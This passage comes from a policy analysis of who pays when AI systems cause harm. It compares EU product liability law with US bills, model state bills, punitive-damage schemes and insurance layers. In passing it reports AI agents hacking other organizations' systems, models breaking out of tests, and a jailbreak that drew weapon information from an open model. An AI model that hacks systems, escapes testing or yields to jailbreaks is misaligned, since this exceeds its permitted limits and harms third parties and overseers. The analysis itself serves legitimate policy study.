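Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The property must not be used exclusively for work, and the data must not be used for work at all. Health insurers and others who have compensated a victim can take over the claim. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim by themselves. *Agents IA* (2026), published in October by the French news site ActuIA, contrasted these rules with JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only causes financial loss.

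If the residents in the waterworks case lived in Europe, they could probably sue the waterworks as the manufacturer of poisoned water, because the directive counts water as a product. They would not need to trace the poisoning to the model. This claim would be the easiest to prove, and it would make the organization with the least control over the model liable, much as Beck's thesis predicts. The residents could also sue the software firms, and the waterworks could try to recover its payout from those firms.

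The new directive also forbids caps on a manufacturer's total liability, which mattered in disasters. The 1985 directive let countries cap liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect at 70 million European currency units or more, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. If a defect had caused €1 billion in losses, the German cap would have left more than 90 percent of them outside the strict liability rules.

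EU product liability law provides very little compensation for an economic catastrophe. If a flawed model burned out a power company's transformers and a region lost electricity for a week, the power company could not claim for its equipment, and factories could not claim for lost production. Even a self-employed baker could not claim for an oven used only for work. People can claim if the defect injured them or damaged their belongings. Everyone else must rely on contracts or national liability law, usually with proof of fault.

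### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with these fault-based claims. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any type of damage that national law compensates. A court could have presumed a causal link between a company's breach of duty and an AI's output if the victim showed that the duty was meant to prevent the damage, that the company had broken it, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI before the victim sued.

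After the blackout, the power company could have used these rules to find out whom to sue. The rules would not have given it a new right to compensation, because national law would still have determined what counted as fault and which financial losses were covered.

In September 2024, a study by Parliament's research service recommended widening the proposal and, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, adding strict liability. In February 2025, the Commission instead listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Some critics suspected American pressure, which the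 Commission denied.

The Parliament's legal affairs committee then received Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), which recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to victims. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that Bertolini expected the withdrawal to fragment the law between countries but considered the original proposal worse than no legislation. These positions are compatible, since the proposal would have added a layer of European procedure to 27 different national laws on fault. Making a single operator liable would simplify claims, as it does in nuclear law, but legislators would again have to decide which firm counts as the operator.

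The debate has revived since the summer's incidents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left. One concern is harm during testing. The new product rules may cover some of this harm, because they apply to companies that develop a product for their own use and put it into service in the EU. But a court might not regard testing a model as putting it into service.

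Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament's centrist parties are split over whether to bring back liability rules. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". This is a poor argument for a new law because product liability already covers exploding chargers, and the blackout would be a better example.

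### How the regime does on the five questions

The directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving fault, but it gives businesses and public bodies no such claim. Injured people must still prove that the product was defective, and a dispute about what safety the public can expect from an AI system may closely resemble a dispute about whether the developer tested it properly.

The directive assigns liability to those who control the risk more consistently than nuclear law does. It makes the designer of a faulty component liable together with the firm that used it, and a developer remains responsible for as long as it can update the model. In practice, victims may still sue only the firm whose name is on the product, because the claim against that firm is easiest to prove.

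The directive's weakest point is that a liable company may be unable to pay. It requires no insurance and creates no common fund. Countries may choose to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030.

A victim has a right to the defendant's records, and if the defendant refuses to disclose them, a legal presumption applies in the victim's favor. But the right applies only after a lawsuit begins, and the directive does not require a developer to keep old versions of its model.

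A contract cannot reduce what an injured person may claim. A developer could still put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. However, the European Union also treats a company as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by letting someone else put its name or trademark on a product, so a parent company that lends its brand to a subsidiary may itself be liable. AI developers depend heavily on their brands, so many would find it expensive to avoid this rule.

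## American proposals to make developers pay

The United States has no federal counterpart to the European directive. State law governs most claims over defective products and careless conduct, and Congress has not decided who pays when an AI system injures someone. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that it would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On October 9, a White House task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports or "a failure to take responsibility", but it did not specify a penalty.

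Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, and courts have had few chances to test it. In October 2025, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) suggested that two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides could soon clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. One of them, Megan Garcia's, was settled three months later.

Members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills to settle the question, but none has become law. Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027, lapses when the new Congress convenes, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

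### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists the grounds for suing a developer: a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Businesses could also sue, which the European directive does not allow.

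The bill is less radical than it may sound. It is partly based on a model act by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state bills, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* lists strict liability among the possible claims under the bill. But a victim who challenges a model's design may have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to showing that the developer was careless.

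The bill would count anyone who substantially modifies an AI system as a developer, so it would cover many fine-tuners. A deployer would face the same liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, victims could also sue the deployer as though it had developed the system. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, though an insolvent developer would have little to pay with. If the developer is solvent and in court, the judge would have to dismiss the case against a deployer that had neither modified nor misused the system.

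In the waterworks case, the developer is solvent, so the seller would ask the judge to dismiss the claims against it. But the developer's terms forbade safety-critical uses, and the developer could argue that the seller had deliberately misused the model. If the model had instead come free from a Chinese laboratory that ignored the lawsuit, the victims could sue the seller over the laboratory's design and collect the seller's $90 million. That would leave $910 million unpaid, or slightly less if the fine-tuner paid too.

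The bill would also void contract terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability, including terms between a developer and a deployer. Suppose a contract caps the developer's liability to the deployer at $2 million, and the deployer pays $10 million to people injured by a flaw in the model. If a judge struck down the cap, the deployer could try to recover all $10 million from the developer. Judges would have to decide whether a cap of one year's fees, for example, is unreasonable when both companies have lawyers.

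The act would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Developers would object that nobody could have taken precautions in response to a rule that did not yet exist. The bill needs a new lead sponsor because Durbin leaves the Senate in January.

### The bill on agents that hack

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in the fall of 2026, after companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Before introducing it, Hawley told reporters that developers would be held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call).

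A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a lower standard for developers, ordinary negligence. They would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking. Recklessness is harder to prove because it usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

Either standard would largely close the gap in the federal hacking statute, which requires intentional access. OpenAI knew its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. A prosecutor would only need to show that the company's precautions were unreasonable or reckless, and the obvious evidence would be the monitoring software it left off.

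The lower standard is more troubling in a criminal law than in a civil one. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison, but American law seldom imprisons people for carelessness that injures nobody. Companies that sell legitimate tools for testing computer security also know that their products can be used to break into computers. They would need to know which precautions count as reasonable before they could safely keep selling them.

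### Two drafts in the House

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are outsiders such as the residents of the poisoned city. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* adds that they would sue for damages. Trahan's separate FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations of advanced models but no binding federal safety standards. Her two proposals would therefore rely heavily on the threat of lawsuits to make developers prevent harm.

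The draft SAFE AI Act relies more on regulation. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

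How far this rule extends depends on the word "unintended." The word fits a model that breaks out of a test. It also fits the waterworks overdose, since nobody wanted the model to poison anyone, though the developer would argue that the fine-tuner's model took the action. If a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and the chatbot complies, the terrorist intended the result, so a court might find that the rule does not apply.

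Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has written two template bills that have no legal force until a state legislature adopts them.

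The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It would declare the training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, the category in which American courts already place activities such as blasting with explosives. The developer would pay without proof of carelessness or of any defect. It would have to have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run, and the harm would have to meet one of these thresholds:

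- 100 deaths, or 500 people with substantial injuries or illness
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold whether they come from a single event or add up across all of one developer's models over 12 months. A chatbot linked to 100 separate suicides in a year could therefore meet the threshold if the families could prove that it caused them.

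If several frontier developers contributed to the model, the victims could collect the whole loss from any one of them. The bill covers a developer even if someone else derived the model from the developer's original, including by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). An American company could therefore face a claim over a foreign model derived from its own without permission, unless a court considered the company's contribution too remote.

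The act exempts deployers, most fine-tuners and ordinary compute providers, although victims could still sue them under other laws. The several hundred deaths in the waterworks case would meet the threshold, and the developer would owe the full $1 billion despite being only 20 percent at fault. The act gives the developer no right to recover anything from the fine-tuner or the seller, who were responsible for the other 80 percent.

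The developer might still escape liability for two technical reasons. First, it trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, so the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations, and many capable models are smaller. Second, the bill excludes a model designed and deployed only for "a single, well-defined task", and a system that only sets chlorine doses seems to qualify. The victims would answer that the harm came from the general-purpose model underneath. That dispute would be harder to settle because the exclusion applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

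The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* sets no minimum amount of harm for liability. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, but victims would still have to prove a defect. A court would consider how well the developer had tested the model, whether people could realistically stop it, and whether the developer had warned the firms building on it. Distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm could each owe the full loss.

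A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that publishes a model's weights would therefore struggle to use this defense if someone removed the safeguards. The waterworks developer has a better argument, because the fine-tuner used the model for a purpose that its terms prohibited.

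A much narrower California law is already in force. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by blaming the system's autonomy for the harm. Each company can still argue that another company caused the harm, which is the defense most likely to matter in a long supply chain.

| Proposal and status in December 2026 | Who is liable, and on what standard | Harm covered | Fine-tuners | Compute providers | Can contracts shift the cost? |
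|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act; Senate bill | Developers, for defects and failure to warn; deployers in some cases | Harm to consumers or businesses | Yes, after a substantial modification | Probably not | Not by an unreasonable limit |
| AI Agent Accountability Act; Senate bill | Developers and operators, for recklessness or negligence, depending on the account | Hacking | If they count as developers | Not named | Not for criminal penalties |
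| CLAIM Act; House draft | Developers; standard not yet clear | Harm to third parties | Not yet clear | Not named | Not yet clear |
| SAFE AI Act; House draft | Developers, for a model's unintended actions | Harm to third parties | Not yet clear | Not named | Not yet clear |
| ARCH Act; model state bill | Frontier developers, strictly | Catastrophes above a threshold | Only if they are frontier developers | No, unless they help shape the model | Only among frontier developers |
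| Frontier AI Product Liability Act; model state bill | Developers, distributors and deployers, for a defective model | Any harm that state product law covers | Yes, if their work helped cause the harm | If they offer the model to customers | No indemnity for the developer |
| California's autonomy law; in force | Creates no new liability; bars one defense | Any | Yes | If they used the AI | No effect |

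### Punitive damages for a warning accident

Strict liability has little effect on a developer that cannot pay for the disaster it might cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed addressing this by combining strict liability with punitive damages, which a court awards beyond the victim's loss. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish malice or recklessness, but Weil would use them when an accident small enough to compensate reveals the risk of a disaster whose damages no court could collect.

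Take the developer worth $10 billion that faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. A court could collect only $10 billion afterward, so the uncollectable part of the expected loss is 0.001 × $190 billion, or $190 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a minor accident that costs someone $5 million. The extra damages for that accident would be:

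uncollectable expected loss per year ÷ yearly chance of the minor accident = $190 million ÷ 0.05 = $3.8 billion

The developer can pay this amount, unlike the $200 billion. Suppose the $20 million of extra tests would halve the chance of both accidents. Under ordinary strict liability, the tests would save the developer about $5 million a year in expected damages, so it would skip them. With Weil's damages, they would save it about $100 million, roughly what they are worth to society, so it would run them.

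The method works only if minor accidents are fairly common. If the chance of a minor accident were 1 percent a year instead of 5 percent, the award would have to be $19 billion, more than the developer owns. With these figures, the minor accident must be at least 19 times as likely as the disaster. If a danger caused no minor accidents before it killed a million people, there would be no earlier case in which to award damages.

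The minor accident must also share a cause with the disaster. If the developer could prevent the minor accident with a $1 million patch that did not reduce the larger danger, it would buy the patch and avoid the award. Weil would therefore reserve the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the uncollectable risk. A jury would have to judge that connection as well as the two probabilities. If the true chance of disaster were 0.01 percent, the correct award would be $380 million. No one has enough experience of AI disasters to know which figure is right.

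Constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court ruled that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be valid, and Weil's award in this example is 760 times as large. That limit is open to some argument. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did. But in 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. A court might decide that this rule doesn't cover Weil's award, because the people it concerns have not been hurt yet, but a developer ordered to pay $3.8 billion would certainly appeal.

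Neither model state bill includes damages of this kind. They could not work under the ARCH Act as written, because a $5 million accident would fall far below its thresholds. The Hugging Face intrusion might not lead to an award either, since a court could decide that the company suffered no loss the law compensates.

### Benefits the developer cannot capture

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it charges a developer for all the harm its model does, while the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a year to the public, the developer earns $200 million of that, and the model causes $300 million a year in accidents that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The public gains $700 million overall. A careful developer would owe nothing for those accidents under negligence and would keep selling the model, but under strict liability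 it would lose $100 million a year and withdraw the model.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the same model were worth only $250 million to the public, it would do $50 million more harm than good each year, but a negligence rule would let the developer keep selling it. The choice of liability rule therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. A model that finds a cure for a disease might help millions of such people, but the developer of a customer-service chatbot can charge for most of the benefit it provides.

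A government could answer Ramakrishnan's objection by subsidizing useful research directly, while still making developers pay for the harm they cause. The objection is also weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. Strict liability would cost the $10 billion developer only $10 million a year, far less than the $200 million in annual losses its model is expected to cause. The objection applies more strongly to Weil's version, which would make the developer bear nearly all of the $200 million.

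Another argument against strict liability is Shavell's point that negligence can give a poorly funded firm better incentives, but this depends on courts knowing which precautions are enough. There is little agreement on that for frontier models, which is a reason to prefer strict liability for now. Binding safety standards would strengthen the case for a negligence rule, because a jury could compare the developer's conduct with a written standard.

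### What liability does to disclosure

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the usual argument that liability gives developers a financial incentive to find and fix risks before release. Ramakrishnan argues that liability also discourages developers from investigating and reporting risks. A developer that investigates and finds a flaw has created evidence, and may then have to pay for a repair or explain to a jury why it did not.

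Negligence liability makes this problem worse, because a company's knowledge is central to whether it was careless. Under strict liability, a memo predicting the accident does not change what the company owes in ordinary damages, so the company has less reason to avoid writing one. It still has a reason to hide evidence linking its model to the harm.

Weil's damages would create the strongest incentive to hide an accident. In the example, a developer that could keep the minor accident out of court would save $3.8 billion. It could offer the victim $50 million, ten times the loss, to settle confidentially. Most victims would accept, and regulators and other developers might never learn of the weakness. Ramakrishnan's extra damages for concealment would reduce this danger, but only if employees or investigators discovered the concealment.

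The second model state bill would require a developer to keep its logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after releasing a model. If the developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case. This would make destroying records risky, but the only penalty under the bill for choosing a weak test is that the jury may count the poor testing against the developer. The list of records also leaves out the model itself, so an expert might be able to read what it did but not run it again.

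Aviation keeps some safety reporting separate from blame. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run program. Federal law also bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash as evidence in damages suits, but they can still sue the airline and use the underlying facts. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for voluntary reports of near misses without giving developers immunity for the harm they cause. This protection would work less well for AI than for pilots unless the regulator could check the reports, as crash investigators can examine a wreck.

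### Open models and small firms

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban models with public weights, arguing that these models strengthen defenses and increase transparency. Liability could have a similar effect to a ban. Under the ARCH Act, a developer that published a frontier model would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified versions. The developer would earn nothing from most of the model's users and could not recall the model, so a cautious developer would keep the weights private.

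The companies have commercial reasons for their view. So does Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who doubts that open models improve security and whose company sells access to closed ones. Some evidence supports him. According to 葉's report, the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. This shows that the model's safeguards were weak, but not that a criminal could have used the answers successfully.

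Strict liability would also affect American developers more than foreign ones. Moonshot may have few assets that an American court could seize. If American companies stopped publishing their models while Moonshot continued, users could switch to Moonshot's, and victims could not collect damages from the developer. Republican senators raised a broader version of this concern at Hawley's September hearing, where Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses the enforcement problem. It would require foreign developers to name an American agent to receive lawsuits, and if a developer stayed out of reach, the companies using its model would be liable in its place.

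That answer is hard on small businesses. A startup that builds a product on a free Chinese model could be liable for design choices it didn't make and can't fully inspect. It could buy access from a solvent American developer instead, but that would give the richest companies another advantage. The ARCH Act is easier on small firms, because it covers only those that train very large models and control frontier ones, and it exempts accredited universities. But under the institute's product bill, a small deployer that was slightly at fault could owe the entire loss if everyone else at fault was bankrupt.

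### Why the sponsors also want regulation

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than the government does, while safety regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, so relying on either alone would leave a serious gap. A regulator may not know which test to require, and a developer that does know has too little to lose by skipping it.

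Many supporters of liability seem to agree. In September 2026, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate in a letter for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the two model liability bills, signed the letter, so it does not think lawsuits are enough. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) had already compared several approaches to liability for autonomous AI and called for research on combining them.

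Hawley has also proposed regulation. A bill he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal in the same week as the AI LEAD Act would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. The draft SAFE AI Act combines regulation and liability. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, so they could catch some dangers before anyone had grounds to sue.

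Regulation can be slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The White House moved faster by giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, but a future president could drop this policy more easily than Congress could repeal a statute. Liability would still be useful after regulation began, because a developer can pass every required test and still know about a danger that the tests miss. Under the institute's product bill, compliance alone does not protect a developer from a claim.

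### Which old failures the proposals repeat

The ARCH Act is the only one of these proposals that clearly lets victims recover without proving either fault or a defect. Like nuclear law, it makes one part of the industry liable to victims, but it holds the designer liable and protects the operator, while nuclear law does the reverse. This works well when a developer hosts its own model and can correct it. In the waterworks case, however, it would place liability on the original developer, even though the fine-tuner and the seller could have prevented the deaths most easily. The AI LEAD Act and the institute's product bill match liability to control more closely, because they cover companies that alter a model as well as the one that first trained it.

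The AI LEAD Act and both model bills would create large liabilities without requiring insurance, a reserve or a common fund. They repeat the failures of Bhopal and the bankrupt mortgage lenders because they don't ensure that those held liable can pay. Making a deployer liable in place of an insolvent developer helps only if the deployer can pay. It also extends liability down the supply chain, as Georgia's short-lived law on predatory loans did, though companies would find a federal act harder to boycott.

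The product bill's six-year rule would help prevent a repeat of the Bhopal case, where the victims settled without seeing Union Carbide's toxicity studies. The ARCH Act has no such rule. Victims suing under it would need less evidence because they would not have to show a defect, but they would still have to connect the harm to a particular model, and the developer would hold most of the logs.

Both model bills restrict contracts more than Superfund does. Superfund lets a polluter arrange by contract for another company to reimburse it, while these bills would void a customer's promise to cover a frontier developer's liability. But a state can guarantee this only in its own courts. The big suppliers' contracts mostly choose California law and often private arbitration, so a developer sued under a Texas version of one of these bills might still enforce the customer's promise elsewhere. The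 bills would also void arbitration clauses, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that federal arbitration law overrides such state rules. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would not have this weakness, because Congress can make an exception to its own law.

Company structure remains the easier way to avoid liability. The model bills cover a parent company only if it exercises day-to-day authority over developing, training, testing or releasing models, and they exempt passive investors. This is close to the *Bestfoods* test for when a parent is liable for a subsidiary's pollution, so a thinly funded subsidiary with its own staff would probably still protect its parent.

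## Proposals to cap, excuse or insure catastrophic liability

SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would have created a safe harbor protecting developers from liability for the largest disasters if they met stated conditions. A developer with that protection would not need a thinly funded subsidiary to avoid paying for them. Other proposals would keep the developer liable up to a cap and have insurers, competitors or taxpayers cover the rest.

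### The Illinois shield

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either by contributing to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

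In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a summary of its test results. The bill listed topics for the protocol but set no minimum standard of safety. The developer could redact proprietary information, and could skip both documents for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

Under the thresholds, a careless developer could have owed damages for 99 deaths but nothing for 100. The shield also covered conduct that resembled a crime but did not cover honest mistakes, so in the waterworks case the developer might have had to argue that a person who set the same dose would have been committing a crime. If that argument succeeded, the victims could still have sued the fine-tuner and the seller, which together have only $100 million to cover a $1 billion loss.

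OpenAI testified for the bill and said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that fault typically does not matter for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove when AI is involved.

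OpenAI changed its position in May. In written testimony quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer said "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The bill never left committee, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows no action after May 22.

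Both companies supported another bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and pay for annual independent audits of their compliance, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Victims cannot sue under it, and the audits start only in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), calls for a federal testing body to prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". But accountability also helps prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has more reason to avoid one.

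### Disclosure, certificates and other people's crimes

The federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025, would require more of developers and protect them in fewer cases. It would excuse a developer only for errors its product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor, is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including those hidden from users. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

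The developer would also have to warn professionals about known failures and update its documents within 30 days of discovering a new failure. If it missed that deadline and someone was hurt as a result, it would lose its protection. A duty like this might have saved the waterworks, because the developer knew that its model often ignored warnings. But the residents were not a professional's clients, so the act would not apply to them.

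The Office of Senator Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argues that differing state rules discourage investment, and that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. But a responsible professional may not be liable. If a model misreads a scan in a way nobody had documented, the doctor took reasonable care and the developer is immune unless it was reckless, so the patient may have no one to sue. Thousands of patients could be in this position if thousands of doctors use the same model.

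Another approach is to limit the liability of developers that pass a private audit. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The proposal by Kierans and colleagues is milder, since it would only cap certified developers' liability. An auditor can examine material too sensitive to publish, but a developer could shop for a lenient auditor, as banks could with rating agencies.

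NetChoice, a technology trade association with reason to oppose audits, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that auditors could not feasibly do what the Illinois law requires. If it is right, its argument counts even more against certification as a safe harbor, which would cancel victims' claims on the basis of a worthless certificate, than against SB 315's audits, which would only waste developers' money.

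The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, and it requires nothing from developers in return. States could still enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the idea to the statutory defenses of gun manufacturers. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* contrasts it with Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

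The recommendation does not specify whether "penalize" includes making a developer compensate victims. It also does not separate the criminal's conduct from the developer's own, a boundary that *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) treats as a grey area. A terrorist who gets weapon instructions from a chatbot has broken the law, but the developer may have left out a safeguard that would have blocked the request. Republicans differ on developer liability. According to an article in the National Law Review, Senator Blackburn's draft, released two days before the framework, differs from it on this issue. The framework would not help a developer whose own agents break out of a test, because no third party is involved.

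### Three layers for a $100 billion loss

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear law as a model. It argues that frontier AI developers alone should be liable for catastrophes, up to a cap and without proof of fault, and that the law should require them to insure. Cristian Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a later report he wrote with insurers, academics and AI company staff, suggests adding a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) and a government backstop for losses too large for the industry to cover.

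In a hypothetical scheme, the developer and its insurer would pay the first $10 billion of any loss, the ten largest developers would share the next $20 billion equally, and the government would pay everything above $30 billion.

| Total loss | Developer and its insurer | Industry pool | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $25 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | Nothing |
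| $100 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $70 billion |

In the $100 billion case, the developer that caused the disaster also owes $2 billion as a member of the pool. It and its insurer pay a total of $12 billion, and its nine competitors pay $18 billion. The government could recover its $70 billion by charging each of the ten developers $350 million a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. With a cap but no public layer, victims would recover 30% of their losses.

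Existing layers of compensation are much smaller. The European nuclear treaties provide at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from other member states, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Together, these layers would cover 1.5 percent of a €100 billion loss. The paper also warns that insurers and claimants may dispute what counts as an "AI incident".

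OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay 3 percent of the $10 billion first layer in this example, so a developer would have to raise most of that layer itself. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover to businesses that use AI agents by 2030, if the industry cooperates on data and standards. They also warn that a disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a recession and insurers suddenly withdrew. None of the three layers would compensate people for that lost output.

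### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

The layers can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing the $100 billion disaster, and $20 million of testing would halve that chance. The tests would save society an expected 0.0005 × $100 billion, or $50 million a year. The developer and its insurer would save only 0.0005 × $12 billion, or $6 million, so the tests aren't worth buying for them.

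A fee based on risk for the government's protection would change this, but a flat fee would not. The public layer costs taxpayers an average of 0.001 × $70 billion, or $70 million a year. If the government charged that amount and halved it for a developer that ran the tests, the tests would save the developer $35 million in fees on top of the $6 million, which would make them worth running.

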